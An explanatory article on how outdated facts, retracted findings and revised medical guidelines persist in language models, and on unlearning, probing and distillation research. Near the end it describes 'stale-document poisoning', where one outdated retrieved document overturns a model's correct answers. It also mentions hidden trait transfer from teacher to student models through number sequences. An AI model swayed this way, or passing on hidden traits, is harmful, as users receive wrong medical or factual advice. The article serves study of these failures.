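# Expiry of outdated training influence in long-lived AI systems

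## What it means for training influence to expire

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this in training, when a developer runs it on a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and sometimes its own users' conversations. Training then stops and the developer releases the model, but the world described in that text continues to change. Ministers leave office, medical bodies revise their advice, people withdraw things they had agreed to share, and attitudes that older authors took for granted become less common. The model does not reflect these changes unless someone modifies it or gives it newer information.

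Training influence expires when a model should stop relying on some part of what it learned, because that part no longer holds or the right to use it has ended. Offices have long handled their records this way, using retention schedules, which are approved rules on how long to keep each type of record and what to do with it afterwards. Doing the same with a model is difficult, mostly because it has no separate file to remove, as a clerk would remove an expired record from a shelf.

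### What training leaves in a model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as a large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that interprets them. The model learns its weights in training and uses them to produce every answer. For example, given the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", the model fills the gap more or less at random early in training. As training continues over millions of sentences, slight adjustments to the weights make words such as "right" or "around" more probable. Each sentence slightly changes many weights, which also accumulate small changes from many other sentences.

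Language models can reproduce some of their training documents, even though their weights contain no stored document that anyone could open. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2024) cites cases in which researchers recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early models, and original training texts from the later GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's claim that its models do not retain copies of what they train on is therefore too strong.

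Deleting a page from the training data does not change a model already trained on it, and the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that one can find and remove an item in a training dataset, as in a database, but not in a model. "Removing" data from a model ordinarily means training a new one without that data, which is often too expensive to be practical for today's largest models.

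The same comparison gives the definition of training influence: the difference a piece of training data makes to a model, compared with the same model trained without it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write the effect of removing a document as

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

where z is the document, θ stands for the weights of the model as it is, θ₋z for the weights of a model trained without z, and f for whatever one chooses to measure, for instance the probability that the model names a certain person as prime minister. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data come out slightly different. The comparison is therefore between what such runs typically yield, not between two single models.

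Influence in this sense depends on what else the training data contain. If ten thousand articles name the same prime minister, leaving one out does not change the model's answer, so each article alone has almost no influence on it, even though together they determine it. Matlin and colleagues likewise caution that scores for single documents do not add up to the effect of the group. They also distinguish removing a document from giving it less weight, since an estimate for one does not carry over to the other. For example, a developer who gives old newspapers less weight in the next training run does not learn what would happen if they were removed.

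### How long the effects last

Every model has a training cutoff, the date its developer gives for its newest training data. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, that date is August 2023, according to the company's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Anthropic released the model in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, when its newest training data were almost two and a half years old. All paying subscribers can still talk to it after its retirement, under the arrangements in Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists.

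The training cutoff sets only the latest date a model's knowledge can reach. Its effective cutoff, the date to which its knowledge of a given source or subject best corresponds, is often earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has training data up to July 2025, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification sheet comparing several of the company's models, lists Haiku's knowledge as most reliable up to February 2025.

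Many systems also go through further training, which starts from the existing weights and adjusts them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves partly through further training on its users' conversations, unless they opt out. Where a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can continue training them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which sells a programming tool, built its own coding model by extending the training of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a pair of models for Southeast Asian languages built the same way from two Nvidia models, and lists preserving the originals' reasoning and coding abilities as a design goal. Models built this way are meant to inherit abilities, but they presumably inherit outdated facts too unless someone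 takes steps to prevent it.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it adapts another model's weights, but not if it only copies the architecture. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) shows 146 derivatives of a single IBM model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Influence can also pass through a model's outputs alone when a developer trains another model on them, a practice called distillation. The lineages in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) include two models that started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math and were then trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, along with twelve models that various teams built on those two. A document that influenced Qwen2.5-Math or DeepSeek-R1 may therefore affect these later models, even if their developers never saw it.

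Someone who wanted to withdraw an influence from a popular base model would often not know which other models had inherited it. Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. According to *modelDNA* (2026), naming a model's parent there is optional and nobody verifies the entry, and an earlier count found no documented parent for more than 60 percent of models.

### Demotion, suppression and erasure

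What should happen to expired material depends on what it is. If voters have replaced a prime minister, a model that still names her as the current one is wrong, but she may be the right answer to a question about who governed five years ago. The remedy here is demotion, which means the model stops presenting a fact as current but can still report it as past. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) is an example of demotion, since it remains online for archival purposes with a note saying that a newer version has replaced it. Demotion requires the model to know more, because it needs the old fact, the new one and some idea of when the change happened.

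A treatment recommendation that a medical body has revised is less simple. A doctor reading a ten-year-old chart needs to know what the old recommendation was, so demotion suits her. But a patient who asks a health app about treatment may take in the drug's name and dose and miss the word "formerly". For that app, a developer may prefer suppression, in which the model stops saying something although its weights still hold it. One way to do this is to filter answers before the user sees them. Anthropic takes a similar approach to personal details in training data from public websites. It has only a limited ability to find one person's data in that material, so it uses techniques that make Claude less likely to reproduce such details. The drawback of suppression is that a doctor using the same health app can't get the old recommendation either.

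According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's storage systems within 30 days, and it is not used to train future models. If the user had allowed training, however, the data remain in training runs already in progress and in models that have finished training. Anthropic may keep de-identified copies of chats that users have opened to training for up to five years, but it has committed to preserving the weights of public models, including any trained on those chats, for as long as the company exists.

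Demotion makes no sense for this conversation because nobody wants the model to report it as something the user used to say. Suppression would keep it out of the answers but leave its effects on the model in place. If the user wants those effects gone too, she wants erasure, which leaves the model as it would have been had it never trained on the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same example, a customer who asks a service to delete a chat history, and describes the goal as future responses that the removed content no longer shapes. Methods that try to achieve erasure, exactly or approximately, without full retraining are called machine unlearning.

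None of the three neatly fits a moral attitude common in older texts, such as the assumption in much nineteenth-century fiction that a wife owes her husband obedience. Suppression would leave a model unable to explain the novels. Erasure has no clear target because nobody can list the documents that carry the attitude. Bogen and colleagues point out more generally that removal works on discrete items in a training set, not on the patterns a model has drawn from many of them. Demotion, as it applies to the prime minister, covers only what the model states. A model could correctly describe the attitude as outdated and still, when a woman asks whether to take a job in another city, tell her to settle the question of her husband's consent first. This case requires a demotion that extends to judgement, so that the model can report the attitude without basing its advice on it.

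Erasure doesn't achieve everything that the milder aims do, and Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show why. A developer could train a new model without a single copyrighted picture of him, and the model might still produce something that looks like him, because models generalise beyond the exact content of their training data. Likewise, if the user mentioned an illness both in the deleted conversation and on a public forum, a model trained without the conversation may still bring the illness up. Keeping it out of the answers would take suppression as well. For the former prime minister, erasing only one newspaper's archive would be useless because the others still name her, and erasing everything about her would be harmful because the model would lose the history that demotion preserves.

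### Outdated, false and unlawfully obtained

Some claims in training data were false from the start rather than made outdated by a later change. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of fact by four things: a question, an answer that was correct before a certain date, a newer answer that is correct after it, and the date itself. A claim that was always false has no such date. If a researcher invented the results of a drug trial, the journal's retraction has a date, but the results were already false before it. A model should report them as something people once believed, not as formerly correct, and the correction applies to answers about both the past and the present.

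The revised treatment is closer to this border than the prime minister, whose term really ended. When a medical body revises its advice because of better evidence, the recommendation changes but patients' bodies do not. "Doctors recommended this until 2019" can be true and outdated, while "this was the best treatment until 2019" may never have been true. The moral attitude is a similar case, with more room for dispute. Many people once held it, but whether it was ever right is a moral question, and many who reject a wife's duty of obedience would say that no such duty existed in 1850 either.

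Unlawfully obtained data is a separate problem from outdated data, since it may be accurate and fully up to date. Brännvall and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which trained facial recognition models on images of people's faces. National regulators in Europe fined the company, and its product stayed available. The objection was to the company's use of the photographs without consent, not to their age, and it applied from the first day. It also applies when the data is useful. Matlin and colleagues insist that evidence of what a document contributes to a model never confers permission to train on contested data.

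The deleted conversation is a case of expiry if the user had agreed to training, because the company had her permission when it used the chat and that permission ended on a later date. It can look like the kind of case just described because the likely remedy is the same.

### Rules from several fields

Records management, archival practice, data protection law and machine unlearning developed separately, and none sets a general rule for when a model must stop relying on what it learned. Retention schedules govern how long an organisation keeps its documents, and archivists judge which documents have lasting value, but both practices developed around records that someone can locate and remove. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often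 read it as covering trained models too, but Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as still very much up for debate. Either way, the article covers only personal data, so it does not apply to a superseded treatment guideline. Computer scientists have created unlearning methods, but Xue and colleagues find no standard framework for verifying that a removal has worked.

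## Why outdated facts persist in trained models

A language model can give an outdated answer for two reasons. The newer fact may be missing from its weights, for instance because a minister took office after the training cutoff. Or the weights may hold both facts, but the model still gives the old one. Adding a date to the question can correct the answer if the weights hold the newer fact; otherwise, someone has to supply it.

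### Old pages in new training data

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation collects in repeated rounds. A round from 2023 includes pages that were still online that year but had not been updated since 2016. Some websites also republish Wikipedia articles without updating their copies.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data* (2024). They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured several models' perplexity on each version. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a high probability to the words of a text, often because it trained on that text or something similar. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

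The RedPajama model was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in 2019. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters can miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

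The best evidence that these old copies cause the lag comes from Pythia, a family of research models. Its training collection included three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia by design, and Pythia's effective cutoff is that month. A second version of Pythia was trained on the same collection after deduplication removed the extra copies, and its effective cutoff is earlier. Repeated copies of a source's current version can therefore outweigh the old ones, and routine deduplication can undo the benefit.

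A model with low perplexity on the Wikipedia of 2019 may still not name the office-holders of 2019, because perplexity reflects the wording of whole passages, most of which has nothing to do with who holds an office. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested verb tense instead. They gave 13 base models, which have not had the further training that would make them assistants, openings such as "In 2021 there" and recorded whether a past-tense verb or a present or future one was more probable next. The first year for which the past tense was no longer more probable marks the model's present. On average, that year fell within about ten months of the end of the training data, whereas perplexity estimates were off by 2.7 years on average and by 55 months for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

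Van Adrichem and colleagues count that 55-month gap as an error because they want to know when the training data end, but it is also informative about expiry. Llama 3.1 8B has learned enough from recent text to use tenses almost correctly for 2023, while its version of Wikipedia most closely matches the one from May 2019.

Measuring perplexity also requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) quotes Marc Marone, a researcher on the perplexity study, as saying that the team analysed some closed models but could not verify the findings. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, avoid the problem by asking models questions. They had a language model draft questions from news articles, checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 about news events between 2021 and 2025. The same model scored each answer from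 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical method to find the dates at which scores drop. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated training cutoff.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events. The second drop agrees with Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an earlier training phase. Their own results make this doubtful, because at least eleven models from nine developers have a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. The questions may simply get harder at that point, or the developers may share a data source that contains less material from then on.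 The first drop is also harder to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost half of the questions in the middle period and may have been able to answer some of them.

The stated dates look more reliable for recent models. *FinCutBench* (2026) measures how recent a model's knowledge of finance is, and its estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer Haiku 5.5 match the months Anthropic gives for their reliable knowledge. Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge still ends five months before its training data do, but Anthropic now discloses that lag.

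### Two answers in the same weights

Old copies explain why training data contain so much outdated text. They do not show what a model does when its data contain the newer fact as well. Hossain and colleagues, whose description of a changed fact appeared earlier, looked for models that hold both answers and prefer the old one. They call this parametric temporal conflict ("parametric" because parameters is another word for weights). Their definition has two parts:

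$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q)$$

$$P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

Here q is a question, a_old and a_new are the older and newer answers, and c is a cue such as "As of 2023". The model gives the older answer a higher probability when the question has no date, and the newer answer a much higher probability when it has one.

Hossain and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to collect 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024. The offices were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. In each case the successor took over directly, and the predecessor had served long enough to appear in training text. There were two types of question, a plain one about who holds the office and a dated one about who held it on a date within the successor's term.

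A model that had barely encountered the successor could meet both conditions by luck if it gave both names very low probabilities. The study therefore keeps a record only if the model, when asked the dated question, gives the successor's name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a word or part of one), or a probability of about 5 percent per token. The smallest of the four models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, passed this filter on 28 percent of the records, and Llama 3.1 8B passed on 66 percent.

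Among the records that passed, the share of conflicts ranged from 4.1 percent for the smallest model to 10.3 percent for Llama. Llama preferred the older name in roughly 4,700 of all 8,746 records, slightly more than half, but only 596 of those, about one in eight, met the definition of a conflict. Many of the others are probably due to chance, since a model that knew nothing about a football club's coaches would also prefer the earlier of two names about half the time. The study also samples only offices that changed hands, so its rates do not measure how often ordinary users get an outdated answer.

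Heads of state had the highest conflict rates, from 6.6 to 23.5 percent depending on the model. A plausible explanation is that the training data contain more text about former leaders than about their successors. If a president leaves after eight years and the data end six months later, they contain eight years of news about her and six months about her successor. Hossain and colleagues suspect a similar cause but could test it only indirectly. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, and only Llama, which has a later training cutoff, had a substantial rate for changes from 2022 to 2024.

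The amount of older text in the training data is probably not the only reason outdated facts persist. Ai2 trained its open OLMo 2 models first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, higher-quality one. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that when the second stage began, the year implied by the models' verb tenses moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The second collection contained more recent text, and coming last may have given it extra weight.

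Putting a short date, such as "In 2023:", before the plain question produced a preference for the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of the identified conflicts. Some success was expected, because a case counts as a conflict only if a dated question already brings out the newer name, but the figure shows that the result usually survives a change of wording. Giving the date worked better than an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, which succeeded in only 15 to 42 percent of cases.

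All these figures compare the probabilities of two names. When the researchers let the models write freely, the models often began writing definitions, and neither a date nor any other intervention consistently led them to produce the newer name. Base models are poor at answering questions, so this may not matter much for assistants, but the study alone doesn't establish that.

### What a date changes inside the model

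A language model processes text in a series of layers, 28 or 32 of them in the models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from this list and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the list for the question's last token determines which word comes next.

Activation patching tests which of these numbers affect the answer. Researchers run the model on the plain question and on the dated one, then repeat the plain run but overwrite part of the residual stream at one layer with the numbers from the dated run. If the answer changes, the copied numbers contained something that can change it. Hossain and colleagues did this at the last token of the question, and at the best layer they reversed the preference in 72 to 85 percent of conflicts.

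That layer was late in the network in every model, and in Llama it was the last. By then the model has nearly computed its answer, so copying the numbers is close to copying the answer. The Mistral 7B result is more informative because patching worked almost as well from layer 18 onwards, well before the end.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a year in the prompt affects the model's answer. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right continuation is Real Madrid, or Juventus if the year is 2020. They stopped selected tokens from drawing on the year and measured the probability of the right club. Blocking the player's name lowered that probability in the early and middle layers, while blocking the last token lowered it from the middle layers onwards. Information about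 the year thus reaches the answer both through the name and directly, and most questions use both routes.

Niwa and colleagues also copied the numbers the model computed at the player's name from a run about one year into a run about another. This raised the score of the player's club in the first year, lowered that of his club in the second, and left his other clubs' scores almost unchanged. A general "2010" component, estimated from other people and organisations, reproduced at most a quarter of the effect, so the year seems to select among the facts stored about this player. The study covers only questions that the models already answered correctly for at least two years, so its findings apply only to successful recall of dated facts.

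A question without a date gives a model no cue for choosing between conflicting facts. Hossain and colleagues tried to supply that cue directly. They averaged the change that a date makes to the residual stream across many conflicts, then added the resulting direction while the model processed the undated question. They repeated the experiment with random directions to test whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well.

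| Model | Date in front of the question | Averaged direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 38% | 31% |

The percentages are the share of conflicts in which the model favored the newer name. In the two Qwen models, the averaged direction clearly has an effect that a random direction does not. In Mistral and Llama, the averaged and random directions differ by five to seven percentage points, which is weak evidence that one direction carries the preference. Pushing in a random direction also reverses the preference in a sixth to a third of conflicts, so many of these preferences must be slight. In every model, typing a date into the prompt is a better remedy than the edit.

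### Detecting an outdated answer

Ideally, a system would recognize when its answer is likely outdated and then add a date or search the web. Two studies from 2026 tried to detect outdated answers from a model's internal activations, with apparently opposite results. Both used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the residual stream.

Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to recognise questions that involve parametric temporal conflict. They report its accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen question with such a conflict higher than a randomly chosen question without one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Their probe scored between 0.47 and 0.66, which is little better than chance. The success rates in their other experiments therefore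 apply to conflicts that the researchers had already identified by knowing both answers.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) did far better in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.95 across six models (the abstract gives a slightly lower range, 0.80 to 0.93), but on a different task. They labelled 3,511 questions about who held an office in a given year, separately for each model. A question counts as "drifted" if the right person took office after that model's training cutoff. The newer fact is then missing from the weights, whereas in a parametric temporal conflict it is present, so success at one task is little evidence about the other.

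Methods that rely on a model's confidence failed on the drift task, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. A model that names a former prime minister is recalling something it learned well, as it is when it names a current one. About 31 percent of the outdated recalls had higher confidence than the typical correct answer. Elbadry and colleagues also found that their probe's direction is almost perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, so a detector built on either of those would have little information about whether an answer is outdated.

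A model's internal numbers can indicate a change that happened after its training, even though its weights cannot contain a record of the event. The weights can contain reasons to expect the change. For example, a president may have been close to a term limit when the training data ended, an election may have been due, or the office may be one that changes hands almost every year. The year in the question would also help, because a new officeholder becomes more likely as more time passes after the training cutoff. The main results cover only questions about years after the cutoff, so telling years before the cutoff from years after it cannot raise the scores, but differences among the later years still could. The three models with the earliest cutoffs, and so the widest range of later years, had the highest scores.

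To support their claim that the probe reads what each model has learned, Elbadry and colleagues chose offices that changed hands between two models' training cutoffs and asked both models the same question. Llama 2, for example, has a cutoff of September 2022 and Qwen 2.5 one of June 2024, so a change in spring 2023 could appear in Qwen's training data but not in Llama 2's. In the seven main pairs, the earlier model's probe gave the higher score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998. Because the question was identical for both models, they conclude that it cannot explain the difference.

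That conclusion doesn't follow, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. Questions about 2024 often counted as drifted in the training examples for Llama 2's probe, but usually not in those for Qwen's. Two probes that read only the year could therefore produce much the same pattern.

A fairer test would be to train a probe on Llama 2's activations using Qwen's labels. If that probe also gave low scores to changes from spring 2023, which Llama 2 could not have learned about, the low scores would come from the labels rather than from what the model had learned. Another option would be to compare scheduled departures with deaths and sudden resignations, which no model could predict.

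Some of the study's evidence fits the idea of expectation. When the researchers strengthened the direction that separates outdated answers from correct ones, the outdated name's score fell, while the real successor's rose or stayed about the same. The same pattern appeared for other kinds of answer, and the researchers interpret the direction as representing competition between possible office-holders rather than outdatedness itself. A well-known opposition leader would be such a competitor before winning the election. The probe could still help a system decide when to search the web by providing a good guess about which offices have probably changed hands. But the experiments do not establish that the model has encoded the change.

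### Results on newer models

The experiments on conflict, dates and drift used small models with published weights and at most nine billion parameters. Patching and probing require access to the residual stream, which companies do not offer for their closed models, so the internal findings may or may not carry over to the systems most people use. However, anyone can test the outward behaviour of those systems.

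*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) studies outdated facts in trained models using a reform that changed thousands of facts on one day. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. For example, the former province of Bình Dương is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. Official tables give the right answer for every address, and the few places that the reform did not change serve as a control.

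At least 20 of the 67 models tested had learned about the reform. Yet when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers. Adding just a date to the question raised that share to as much as 100 percent. Hossain and colleagues observed a similar effect in small base models, and these results show it in the written answers of deployed models. A historian asking about an old address might reasonably expect the old province, but a delivery company would send the parcel to a province that no longer exists, and an answer that gives only the old name contains no warning.

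Many systems already give the model today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but this helped surprisingly little in Phan and Nguyen's tests. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers. With reasoning switched on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. They ran each comparison once, on 80 addresses, after seeing their main results, so the exact figures are provisional. The direction is fairly consistent, though, with a date in the question working better than the same date in the system prompt for most models.

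Research on verb tense suggests that outdated facts may persist because a model can repeat a date it is given without treating everything else as of that date. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a false current year in the system prompt of a small OLMo 2 model that they had trained to use such prompts. When asked for the year, the model gave the false one in 94.6 percent of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7 percent. Among the newer models they tried, Qwen 3.5 27B had the best tense result, at 53 percent, although it stated the false year every time. If so, demoting a superseded fact takes more than a line in the system prompt, at least when the model answers without reasoning first.

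### Inheritance from older models

Old influence reaches a new model most simply through its starting weights. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with PLLuM, a model whose developers had continued its training. Mistral Small declined nearly all questions about events in 2025, and the 15 answers it attempted were all wrong. PLLuM got full marks on 8 percent of 252 questions about events after its own cutoff, and no marks on 81 percent. The researchers attribute such differences to how strongly a model has learned to refuse. Further training can apparently make a model less likely to say "I don't know" without supplying the missing facts, which leaves users worse off.

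Outdated facts can also enter a model through synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Developers increasingly train on such data, and distillation depends on it. For example, a teacher model may have learned about the Vietnamese reform but behave like most models in the study. If a developer asks it, without mentioning a date, to write 10,000 questions and answers about addresses, roughly nine in ten of the answers might fail to give the new province alone. A student model trained on those answers would learn mostly the old provinces. Specifying a date in the prompt could have led the teacher to give the new province, but it won't help the student if the student hasn't learned about the reform elsewhere.

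Such text is also hard to recognise as old, because the file is new, and so is the web page if someone publishes it. This adds to the problem Cheng and colleagues found with republished Wikipedia articles, but a rewritten article has no near-identical original for a filter to match. A developer who generates the text could reduce the damage by putting a date in every question or giving the teacher model current documents to work from.

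Even the year a model gives as the current one can come from the data used in later training. Van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the example conversations that turn OLMo 2 into an assistant, and the resulting model gave the current year as 2223. When they removed all examples containing years, the model gave 2021 instead of 2023. Conversations written by an older model that treats 2023 as the present would probably also shift a new model's answer toward 2023.

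A developer could in principle find and correct the statements in these examples, but a model may also pass on traits through text that does not mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in one small open model. The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them.

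If that explanation is right, hidden inheritance is a risk of only one training method; otherwise, some of the teacher's old attitudes might reach the student even after every outdated sentence is removed from the synthetic data. But a liking for cats is a general disposition, and it would be a big leap to assume that a specific fact, such as the name of a former prime minister, could also pass through a list of numbers. Nobody seems to have directly measured how outdated facts pass from teacher to student. Until someone does, there is better evidence for concern about outdated sentences that appear openly in the synthetic data.

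## Retracted findings and replaced guidelines in model answers

Journals retract articles, medical societies replace guidelines, and courts overrule earlier decisions. These changes should be easier for a model to handle than the changes of office-holder in the previous section, because a recognised body has already decided what is out of date and usually published the decision. That decision may be in the model's training data, or a user or search system may supply it with the question. Models do poorly when they rely on training alone and much better, though not reliably, when the prompt includes the relevant text.

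### Retracted articles

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of an article it has published. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models with published weights about 161 retracted articles. All the articles had attracted a lot of attention online, and journals had withdrawn them before October 2023, about nine months or more before the models' training cutoffs. The models could not search the web. Given a title and abstract, gpt-oss-120b described 82 percent of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B 88 percent. (For gpt-oss-120b, nine months may be too short a margin, since Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of news drops off in September 2023.)

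The same models hardly ever made false claims of retraction. When Thelwall asked about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, the three models together made 55 such claims with the full text and 28 with only titles and abstracts. Nearly half of the full-text replies contained no usable answer, but the rate of false claims is tiny even excluding those replies.

The low false-alarm rate is weak evidence that these models can recognize retractions, because a model that always answered "no" would never raise a false alarm and would miss every retraction. These models come close to doing that. Their answers often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the supplied text, which suggests that they searched the text and not their memory. Three retracted articles had been included in the comparison set by mistake, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models caught them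 in eight of nine answers when given the full text. So when one of these models describes an article as not retracted, a reader can conclude little more than that the pasted text includes no notice.

All three models flagged the same 14 articles, where independent guesses would have produced less than one such match, so they probably learned about these cases from similar training text. But the retracted articles were famous and most of the comparison articles were not, so a model might label a notorious article retracted simply because people had attacked it so much. Famous, disputed articles that journals never withdrew would be a better control.

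The models also cannot make up for a missing retraction notice by judging the article themselves. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, it reported errors in at least 97 percent of the articles it gave a verdict on, in every journal. These tests concern an article's status, not whether a model repeats the article's findings or can be made to unlearn them.

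### Revised medical guidelines

A model may give outdated medical advice because it never learned the new guideline, in which case search would help. It may also give outdated advice even when the new guideline is in the prompt, and search would not help much then.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recall current medical guidelines without looking them up. They compared successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time and the older one 15.1 percent. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose the current recommendation 54.9 percent of the time and the older one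 25.3 percent.

Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidelines appear more often in training text because they have had more time to accumulate citations. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, the models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate as they were on current guidance. To demote an outdated recommendation, a model needs to know both the old recommendation and the current one, and these models often don't reliably know either.

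Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested what happens when a model does have the new guideline. Starting from Guan and colleagues' guideline histories, they extracted 1,709 changed recommendations and set up three conditions. In the full-evidence condition, the model receives the old recommendation and passages from the updated guideline, and has to write the new recommendation. The prior-only condition leaves out the new passages, and the closed-book condition gives only the clinical topic. GPT-5 then graded the full-evidence answers of 14 models, including these four:

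| Model | Reflects the change | Clinically correct | Includes every important part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even the best model left out or distorted part of the revision in more than a fifth of its answers. Qwen3-4B, the model Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, failed to incorporate the whole revision in 41.5 percent of cases but kept superseded guidance in only 5.9 percent. More often, it dropped or blurred a detail, such as which patients the advice applies to. The prompt's request for a concise answer probably contributed. Two physicians reviewed 300 answers, in a sample weighted towards certain kinds of revision, and judged 144 of them incomplete, including 61 they considered clinically wrong.

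Old guidance persisted most often where a revision changed only part of a recommendation. Qwen3-4B kept it in 10.7 percent of cases where the strength or certainty of the advice had changed, compared with 3.0 percent where the guideline had added something new. If a guideline changes from "offer this drug" to "consider this drug", most of the old sentence is still right, and the model can easily repeat the outdated part with it. Telling the model to put the new evidence first reduced overall retention of old guidance from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but the share of complete answers hardly changed.

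The old recommendation was also in the prompt, so a model that repeated it may have been copying the prompt rather than drawing on its training. Grading the prior-only and closed-book answers on the same scale would help distinguish these, but only the full-evidence answers were graded. Guan and colleagues' results can't simply replace the missing grades, because choosing among options is easier than writing a complete recommendation. Still, the two studies point to different problems. A model often gives the old advice when it isn't shown the new guideline, and even when it is shown the guideline and changes its advice, as it usually does, it may leave out some of the conditions attached.

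All this assumes that the search system finds the right guideline. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models a single outdated document on questions that they had already answered correctly without help. In medicine, the document overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's, even with no instruction to trust it. When the models were told to follow the document over what they knew, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent, though some of that increase is obedience to the instruction. Even without the instruction, a model that knows the current treatment would have done better with no search at all.

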